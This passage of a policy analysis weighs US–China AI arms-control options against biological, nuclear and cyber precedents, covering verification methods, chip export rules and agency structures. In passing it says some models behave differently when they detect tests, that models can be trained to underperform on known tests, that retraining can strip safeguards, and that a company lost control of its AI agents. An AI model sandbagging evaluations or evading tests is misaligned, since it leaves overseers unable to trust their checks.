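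The declarations did produce one remarkable disclosure in 1992, when Russia used the new section on past programmes to acknowledge that Soviet offensive work had continued until March of that year. But Yeltsin had already admitted the programme, and the Soviet returns of the late 1980s had not revealed it. The form let a government report a programme it was willing to admit, but did not compel disclosure.

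Democracies have also left biological research out of their declarations. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The agencies described both projects as defensive research into what an enemy could do, but the United States had declared neither. Another country's analysts could reasonably have asked how to tell such projects from the early stages of a weapons programme.

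Returns like these are still useful. An analyst with ten years of them can notice a new laboratory or a missing one, and a false entry gives other governments something specific to challenge. Governments could ask AI developers for similar returns on their largest models and data centres, but the biological record suggests that these would have gaps for many years.

### The protocol of 2001

In September 1994 the treaty's member states agreed to negotiate measures to strengthen it, according to a history of the talks by Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part as members of civil society. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages.

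The proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would have been legally binding. Governments would have had to declare their biological defence laboratories and certain other sites, and an international staff would have visited a random selection of them. A member could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or site, including an undeclared site.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no amount of rewording would fix it. Its negotiators had three main reasons.

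The first was commercial secrets, because drug companies feared that visitors would learn how they grew their products. Inspectors of chemical plants deal with a similar worry by letting owners cover equipment, but a microbe is harder to protect because a visitor who took a few cells could grow more. Someone who copied a file of model weights could likewise make more copies.

American officials also wanted to protect their defence laboratories, where scientists study which germs the country is least prepared for. A foreign visitor could learn about those weaknesses, or present legitimate research as a weapons programme.

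The most serious objection was that the protocol would catch few cheats. Inspectors would mostly visit sites that governments had declared, and a government could keep its weapons work elsewhere or clean a room before they arrived. An inspection that found nothing might then give other countries false confidence. European governments replied that the visits did not have to catch everyone. A cheating government would have to build separate secret sites, keep its staff quiet and prepare cover stories, any of which could go wrong.

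The Europeans had the better argument about large programmes. Biopreparat hid thousands of scientists in institutes that looked civilian, and even the brief visits of 1991 raised questions its managers struggled to answer. The American argument is stronger for small programmes. A few weeks after the rejection, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's defence laboratory in Maryland. That laboratory would have been on any list of declared sites, but a routine visit would have been unlikely to catch a scientist working alone.

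Other countries besides the United States also made agreement difficult. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that could have narrowed the treaty, and Iran and several other countries wanted to end export controls on biological equipment. Some of these governments might have blocked the text themselves if the Americans hadn't done so first. In December 2001 the American delegation also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and members did not put verification back on their agenda for 21 years.

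### The working group since 2022

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on seven subjects, including declarations and verification. It decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block a decision. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 but did not. The members' annual meeting that December lasted one day because of Russian procedural objections, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

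Negotiators made faster progress on the text in 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, including the whole section on declarations and most of the section on verification. But every agreed paragraph is provisional until members accept the complete report, and the rest covers old disputes over export controls and the powers of the yearly meeting. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections. The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026.

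After four years of talks, even an agreement would not give the convention inspectors. On verification, the draft would only have the next review conference, in 2027, create another working group to discuss possible measures. Members still disagree on whether all such measures should be legally binding, and in August the American delegation was among those that raised questions about the phrase. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

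The United States and China also disagreed over whether the report should mention the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese and American universities had helped to write. China wanted the guidelines mentioned, and the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence. The guidelines would not have required either government to do anything, so the dispute shows how rivalry can affect even a harmless text.

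### Trump's AI verification system

President Trump surprised the convention's members on 23 September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that his administration would enforce the treaty "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) considers the announcement a real shift for a government that had resisted verification proposals for decades, and urges other members to build on it quickly.

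Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account by a long-time participant in the convention's meetings, notes that the topic took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. On 15 December 2025 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The American flyer for it, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), said the discussion would begin with the question "What exactly is AI?"

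DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification at the end but did not connect it with AI. The Americans submitted no working paper to the December session, and when the August 2026 session opened, the only paper submitted was an Iranian one on attacks against medical and biological sites. CBW Events took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level interest, a more generous reading than The Trench's.

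AI could help check a country's declarations by comparing them with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and job advertisements, and pointing out any laboratory that appears in one source but not another. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such tools could strengthen trust but can't create a verification regime that members have not agreed to.

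Someone would still have to look inside the laboratory. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample. Lewis cites the attack as a mistake about biological weapons, although American officials had suspected the factory of making an ingredient for nerve gas. They acted on remote evidence that many experts later found unconvincing. A program that used similar evidence could make the same mistake faster, and a government accused on the basis of an American AI system's analysis would have an obvious reason to reject the result.

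### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI shares the features that have made promises not to develop biological weapons hard to check. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital secure its systems or a criminal break into them, just as a fermentation tank can produce vaccines or weapons. Private companies do most of the work and have secrets to protect from competitors as well as foreign governments. A team that retrains an existing model to remove its safeguards needs less space than a germ laboratory and leaves no biological traces for inspectors to find.

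The differences between biological weapons and AI mostly make AI harder to control through promises without inspection. Nixon gave up weapons that his generals hardly wanted, and the Soviet Union still cheated. Lewis argues that biological weapons remain unattractive because they are difficult to control and may infect the attacker. Armed forces have no such reason to avoid AI. They want it for intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and drones, so a government that promised to hold back would be much more tempted to cheat than Soviet leaders were in 1972.

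There is also no taboo on AI like the one on germ weapons, and governments boast about their most powerful systems. Governments banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, and hardly any has since defended a right to have them. Even while the Soviet Union was producing anthrax by the tonne, its diplomats denied it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds that no member has ever used the treaty's withdrawal clause, even though the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations and Russia accuses the United States.

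It is hard to know how much the taboo and the treaty have achieved. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. Their poor military value is another good explanation, and the two are difficult to separate because countries that didn't want the weapons could accept the treaty most easily. An optimist about AI would need to show that a promise can hold when the technology is useful, and the biological case offers no evidence of that.

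The closest match is a narrow promise about something both governments already reject. The convention bans pathogens according to their purpose, so it covers one that a government designs with an AI model as fully as one it finds in nature. The United States and China could publicly confirm this without negotiating a new treaty. They could also promise that their own laboratories will not train models for biological weapons work, although neither could easily check on the other.

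A rule about purposes would also avoid disputes over where to set a threshold. Lewis claims that in talks on conventional weapons, Chinese negotiators were careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. An AI limit that used the computing threshold in California's law would make American officials suspect the same tactic, because the largest Chinese models fall well below it. A ban on designing pathogens for use as weapons would apply equally to a large American model and a small Chinese one.

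## Whether AI has the features that made past agreements possible

The nuclear cases suggest that rivals agree more easily when they can check each other's compliance, hold roughly equal positions, control the people doing the work, and have institutions that can negotiate and carry out a deal. Each of these conditions holds only partly for AI. How much that matters depends on what the two governments try to agree on, since a promise about data centres is much easier to check than one about what a model can do.

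### What inspectors could check

Training a frontier model in secret is difficult because it takes so many chips. A developer would need roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 calculations in 100 days. With cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site that size, including its cooling equipment and power lines, and analysts can compare the pictures with customs and electricity records.

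A photograph doesn't show what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this by having each chip occasionally record a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints of randomly chosen chips and repeat short stretches of the training. If the declared run didn't produce the same fingerprints, inspectors would know the chips had been doing something else.

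This method detects large runs much more reliably than small ones. If a hidden run used 10 percent of a site's chips, inspectors who checked 50 chips would miss it about 0.5 percent of the time. If it used 0.1 percent, they would miss it 95 percent of the time.

The chips would also need a tamper-resistant way of recording fingerprints, and inspectors would need a nearly complete count of chips, or a cheat could train a model at an undeclared site. Counting is easier because only a few factories make the most advanced chips, but smugglers already get around the existing controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that smuggled chips would supply 7 percent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

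Inspectors could use digital fingerprints to confirm that a company is running the same model it submitted for testing, but they could not prove that the model is safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it may miss one that a better prompt would reveal, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Retraining is even harder to police. In a month, a site with 750 H100 chips could do less than 1 percent of 10^26 calculations, but that is far more than it takes to remove a finished model's safeguards.

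| Subject of a promise | Could the other side check it? | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Mostly, with satellites and electricity records | Spread the work over smaller sites |
| Number of chips | Partly, with factory and sales records | Smuggle chips or make them secretly |
| A declared training run | In principle, with inspectors and chips that keep records | Use undeclared chips or falsify the records |
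| What a model can do | Partly, by testing it | Train the model to do badly on known tests |
| Small-scale retraining | Hardly at all | Rent a few servers |
| Copies of weights | No | Copy the file |

McGuire claims in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify". He doesn't explain why, and the claim is too broad. It is right about limits on copying weights and mostly right about limits on what models can do, but inspectors could check a limit on very large training runs fairly well if both governments allowed them in.

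Permission to verify an agreement may be harder to get than the technology to do it. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, discusses a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China is hesitant to offer the transparency this would need and may see such proposals as a covert way to hold it back. American companies would also object to Chinese inspectors in their data centres.

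### Whether a bigger American lead would help

In May 2026 McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI. He thinks Chinese leaders will refuse any limit that would leave them behind, because a gap this small lets them believe they can catch up. He would respond with "maximum pressure", closing the loopholes in US export controls until the lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He considers this possible because he expects Chinese production of AI computing power in 2026 to be only about 2 percent of what American firms have.

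McGuire expects such a lead to frighten Chinese leaders. He thinks they would then accept limits on their own models in return for modest limits on American ones, and would keep their word because the United States could use its better models to catch them cheating. He sees two alternatives, letting China catch up and hoping it behaves well, or waiting for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis.

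The nuclear record mostly suggests the opposite, that a country is less willing to accept limits while it is behind. Soviet leaders refused to freeze missile numbers when they were behind and agreed to a freeze after they had caught up. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity for the same reason, and that AI will probably follow this pattern. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and a two-year American lead would strengthen their argument.

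The United States might also have less reason to offer anything. Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) reports Bessent as saying that Washington could talk about AI safety "because we are in the lead". An American government with a two-year lead might feel even more comfortable talking, but it would find it harder to explain to voters why American companies should accept limits.

Singer, by contrast, sees the narrow gap as a reason for each government to care how the other's companies test their models. He expected Chinese models to soon match the best American ones at hacking and pose comparable risks, in which case a careless laboratory in either country could harm both. If the gap were two years, China would still be exposed to American accidents, but the United States would have much less to fear from Chinese ones.

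Shared exposure is a better argument for rules that apply equally to both sides, such as testing a model before release, than for a cap on how capable models may be, which would let the country that is ahead keep its lead. The 1963 test ban applied equally to both sides, and they accepted it despite very unequal arsenals. McGuire is probably right that China would reject a cap now, but his evidence doesn't show that it would reject equal rules on testing.

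### The chip rule and Beijing's reply

The US government adopted part of McGuire's strategy in November 2026. He had identified a loophole that let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries, and a new Commerce Department rule targets this kind of remote access. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

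Under the rule, anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies needs a US licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also cover chips already installed, if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. The threshold is about 750 H100 chips, and operators who already have such customers get 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too.

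The rule could hurt Chinese developers badly. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement, which may be difficult because a data centre in Malaysia may not know who ultimately owns its customer.

On 17 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain behind that complaint, in which the United States would add no new technology restrictions and China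 would keep supplying critical minerals.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, allowing sales to continue, but only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the new date is close to the end of the trade truce on 10 January. The day after the extension, the US government announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that Beijing was "having some patience" but had "many options".

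The pressure did not end the talks, which could give McGuire some encouragement. But his strategy also needs China to accept limits it would otherwise refuse, and China had offered none by the end of November. Its leaders may be waiting until January to respond.

The rule could also make a later agreement harder to verify. Shares in China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International, rose by as much as 9 percent after the announcement because investors expected Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. If those companies do, American officials will have fewer sales records to use in counting chips, and a larger share of China's computing power will come from factories they can't inspect.

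### Private companies and state promises

American and Soviet negotiators could promise to destroy missiles because their governments owned them, but frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies on both sides, describes it as the first technology this important that governments neither developed nor incubated.

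The US government has less formal power over these companies than an agreement on testing would require. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, so that it can run classified tests of the models' hacking capabilities.

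In practice officials have gone further. They used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a "de facto licensing system" and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models, so American models face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. An American negotiator could therefore promise to delay a dangerous release, but that promise would depend on powers that Congress created for other purposes and that a court or a new president could take away.

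China has a more regular system. Its Cyberspace Administration requires developers to register generative AI services and submit security assessments, and a service generally can't reach the Chinese public without clearance. But this authority has limits. When the National Data Administration tried to list the data that large companies hold, the companies reportedly resisted because the data was valuable, according to Asia Society's study.

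States can reach an agreement on a technology that private companies own. Chemical companies helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors visit their plants regularly. But those companies weren't selling nerve gas, so the ban cost them little. An AI agreement might require a developer to hold back its best product while a competitor releases its own.

Reuters reported before the September talks that the Americans had suggested asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. This would avoid the need for new laws, but each government would have to rely on its companies to keep a promise they had not made to anyone abroad. Even a company that complies may lose control of its AI agents, as OpenAI did in July.

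### Agencies that each do part of the job

Asia Society's study, written between the May summit and the September talks, divides the work of governing frontier AI into five jobs. No agency in either country does all five. The table lists the main bodies the study describes.

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories | Research institutes such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |
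| Judging security risks | National Security Agency; civilian cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Weighing the effects on industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission |
| Diplomacy | Treasury; State Department | Foreign Ministry; Commerce Ministry |
| Political decisions | The president and his advisers | Xi and a few senior party leaders |

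The study's main argument is that the gap Xiao describes between expertise and authority also exists inside each government. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations, though it published one on Kimi K3 in July. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for a first conversation with China. Bessent's Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and little background in AI.

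The Energy Department may have the most useful experience, because its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The study suggests that nuclear, biological and similar risks might be an easier first subject than hacking, because neither government wants weapons knowledge to spread, while each accuses the other of cyberattacks.

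China's diplomats and trade officials can negotiate, but they can't give orders to the armed forces, the security services or the industrial planners. According to the study, Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, could become a key figure. He sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so warnings about AI can reach Xi through him. An American delegation might never meet the people whose advice decides the outcome.

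The study argues that an endorsement by presidents "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can test models and act on the results. Its main example is the Geneva talks, which did not continue after the change of American president. The study estimates that a workable arrangement would take at least one to two years.

This explains why agreements might fail after leaders approve them, but it is less convincing as a reason why leaders can't agree at all. Kissinger negotiated much of the 1972 arms agreements through a private channel, and the risk reduction centres came 24 years after the first hotline. According to the study, the talks themselves could also push each government to organise.

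Disagreement within a government may do more immediate damage than a missing agency. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that American agencies disagreed about whether to issue the chip rule, because the Commerce Department's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Zhou, the Commerce Ministry researcher, said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices". A Chinese official who hears a promise from one agency could reasonably wonder whether the others will keep it.

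### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already made one agreement about a harmful use of software that both states and private groups can carry out. On 25 September 2015, during President Xi Jinping's first state visit to Washington, he and President Obama promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security.

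The promise followed more than a year of American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in response. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from stolen secrets. The Washington Post reported on 30 August that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies, possibly before Xi's visit. In early September Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. After the presidents made the agreement, Obama did not impose the sanctions.

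The two governments also set up a hotline for urgent cases and a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which met three times by the end of 2016. On the scale of commitments, the agreement started as a shared principle and for a while also had some working procedures.

Chinese hacking of companies fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it linked to China. It had counted about 60 successful intrusions a month in early 2013 and fewer than 10 a month by the spring of 2016.

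People have explained the fall in several ways:

- The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions made hacking more costly for China, and the agreement confirmed a decision that its leaders were already reaching.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it harder for officers to steal secrets for private profit.
- The work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect, so the true fall was smaller than the measured one.

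These explanations are compatible, and FireEye credited both American pressure and Xi's reforms. The timing means the agreement can't be the whole cause. It may have prolonged the decline, but nobody can say by how much, because the reforms were happening at the same time. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that within days of the announcement, hackers linked to China had tried to break into American technology and drug companies.

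In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month US prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal secrets from companies in at least a dozen countries. China denied the charges. The accusations came during a trade war, which gave the American government a reason to publicize them, but Britain and other allies also blamed China.

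Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable" because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. American companies could often detect a theft without China's help, but a stolen design looks the same whether a ministry or a manufacturer asked for it. A ban on using AI for certain purposes would have the same problem.

The agreement also shows how pressure can work. Obama threatened specific sanctions, and Xi could avoid them by making a promise that required him to give up fairly little. McGuire's chip controls don't allow for such an exchange, because he wants the talks to exclude export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander want the same, and Singer rejects any deal of "chips for safety". Chinese negotiators therefore can't get the controls eased by promising to test models more carefully. The controls might still change their minds by weakening China's position, but the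 events of 2015 don't support that theory.

### Thirteen experts on twelve topics

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked two groups which subjects the talks could handle. One was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people involved in unofficial (Track II) talks on AI safety. He published the results in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

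Each person rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that an official dialogue would make meaningful progress on the topic, given the many ways such talks can fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly considered cooperation valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials gave only two topics a better than 50 percent chance of a productive dialogue. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent.

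| Topic | Above 50 percent feasibility for the former officials | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| Chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats that models could enable | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks from non-state actors | No | Yes |

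Kimmel recommends starting with weapons threats and non-state actors, since experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests generally align. These topics scored well overall because people thought them important or because the Track II group thought them feasible. But the former officials, who were Kimmel's colleagues, expected talks on them to fail more often than not.

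The sample is small, and Kimmel found the participants mainly through his own contacts. The first group included no serving or former Chinese officials, so the survey measures how Americans and people in AI safety expect China to behave. The disagreement is still informative. Former officials have watched talks collapse over Taiwan and other unrelated disputes, which may make them better judges of which talks can survive. But they may also be too pessimistic about a subject the two governments have very rarely discussed.

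The former officials thought software repair was feasible, and it needs almost none of the features that arms control depends on. A Chinese engineer who receives a patch from an American company can check the code herself, so neither side has to count chips or trust the other's intentions. Kimmel adds that software repair would require close cooperation, so officials might find it easier to agree on a statement of principles than to carry out the repairs.

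### A modest exchange or a harder bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for a technical exchange without concessions suits countries that can't verify much and don't trust each other. The plan excludes chip controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American models. Over time, the contacts could grow into an international network of specialists without power to make rules.

Singer wants a similar conversation, limited to the most extreme risks. He thinks it has become possible because China has begun to invest in safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the tests' results resembled his company's. Singer would let each side explain how it organises red teams but not reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information.

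The strongest objection to this approach is that it may be too slow and change too little. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. If he is right, they would double three to six times during the one to two years that Asia Society's study expects the two governments to need. An exchange also does not change companies' incentives. A laboratory may learn an excellent test from its rivals and still skip it because a competitor is about to release a model.

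MacCarthy and Schonander could answer that a failed negotiation would be even slower and might also end the technical contacts. That is a good reason to keep technical contacts separate from negotiations, but it doesn't show that an exchange would reduce the danger in time.

The Center for American Progress's plan for talks on loss of control and a joint slowdown would be harder to negotiate. The Center sees a possible opening in a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also cites Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who thinks the best way to influence China is to be honest about what American researchers are observing and how they are responding.

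A more serious objection to this approach is that much of what a slowdown would have to limit can't be checked. Inspectors might confirm that nobody was doing a giant training run, but they would struggle to see whether researchers had found a better algorithm or used AI agents to improve a model. An honest country could lose its lead without knowing that the other had cheated. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues more broadly that dialogue can drift into constraints that hurt the parties willing to honour them, and advises the US government to hold talks but sign nothing.

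The Center's appeal to self-interest would answer this only if both governments feared an accident more than falling behind. Bessent's refusal to consider a pause suggests that his government does not yet.

The two sides could begin with promises they can check, such as declaring their largest computing sites. They would give up some secrecy, but satellite images already show much of the information. The declarations would also begin the count of chips needed for any later limit. American companies might accept declarations more readily than inspections, though the Chinese government would probably ask how the US planned to use a list of China's data centres while trying to cut off their supply of chips.

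Kimmel suggests a working group on one or two subjects that starts with information that is easy to share and "ratchets up" into technical and political cooperation. This would let officials learn what the other side will disclose before they ask for anything difficult. The second stage is the weak point: the 2015 cybercrime dialogue met regularly with ministers in charge, but the two governments never agreed on how to settle who had stolen what.
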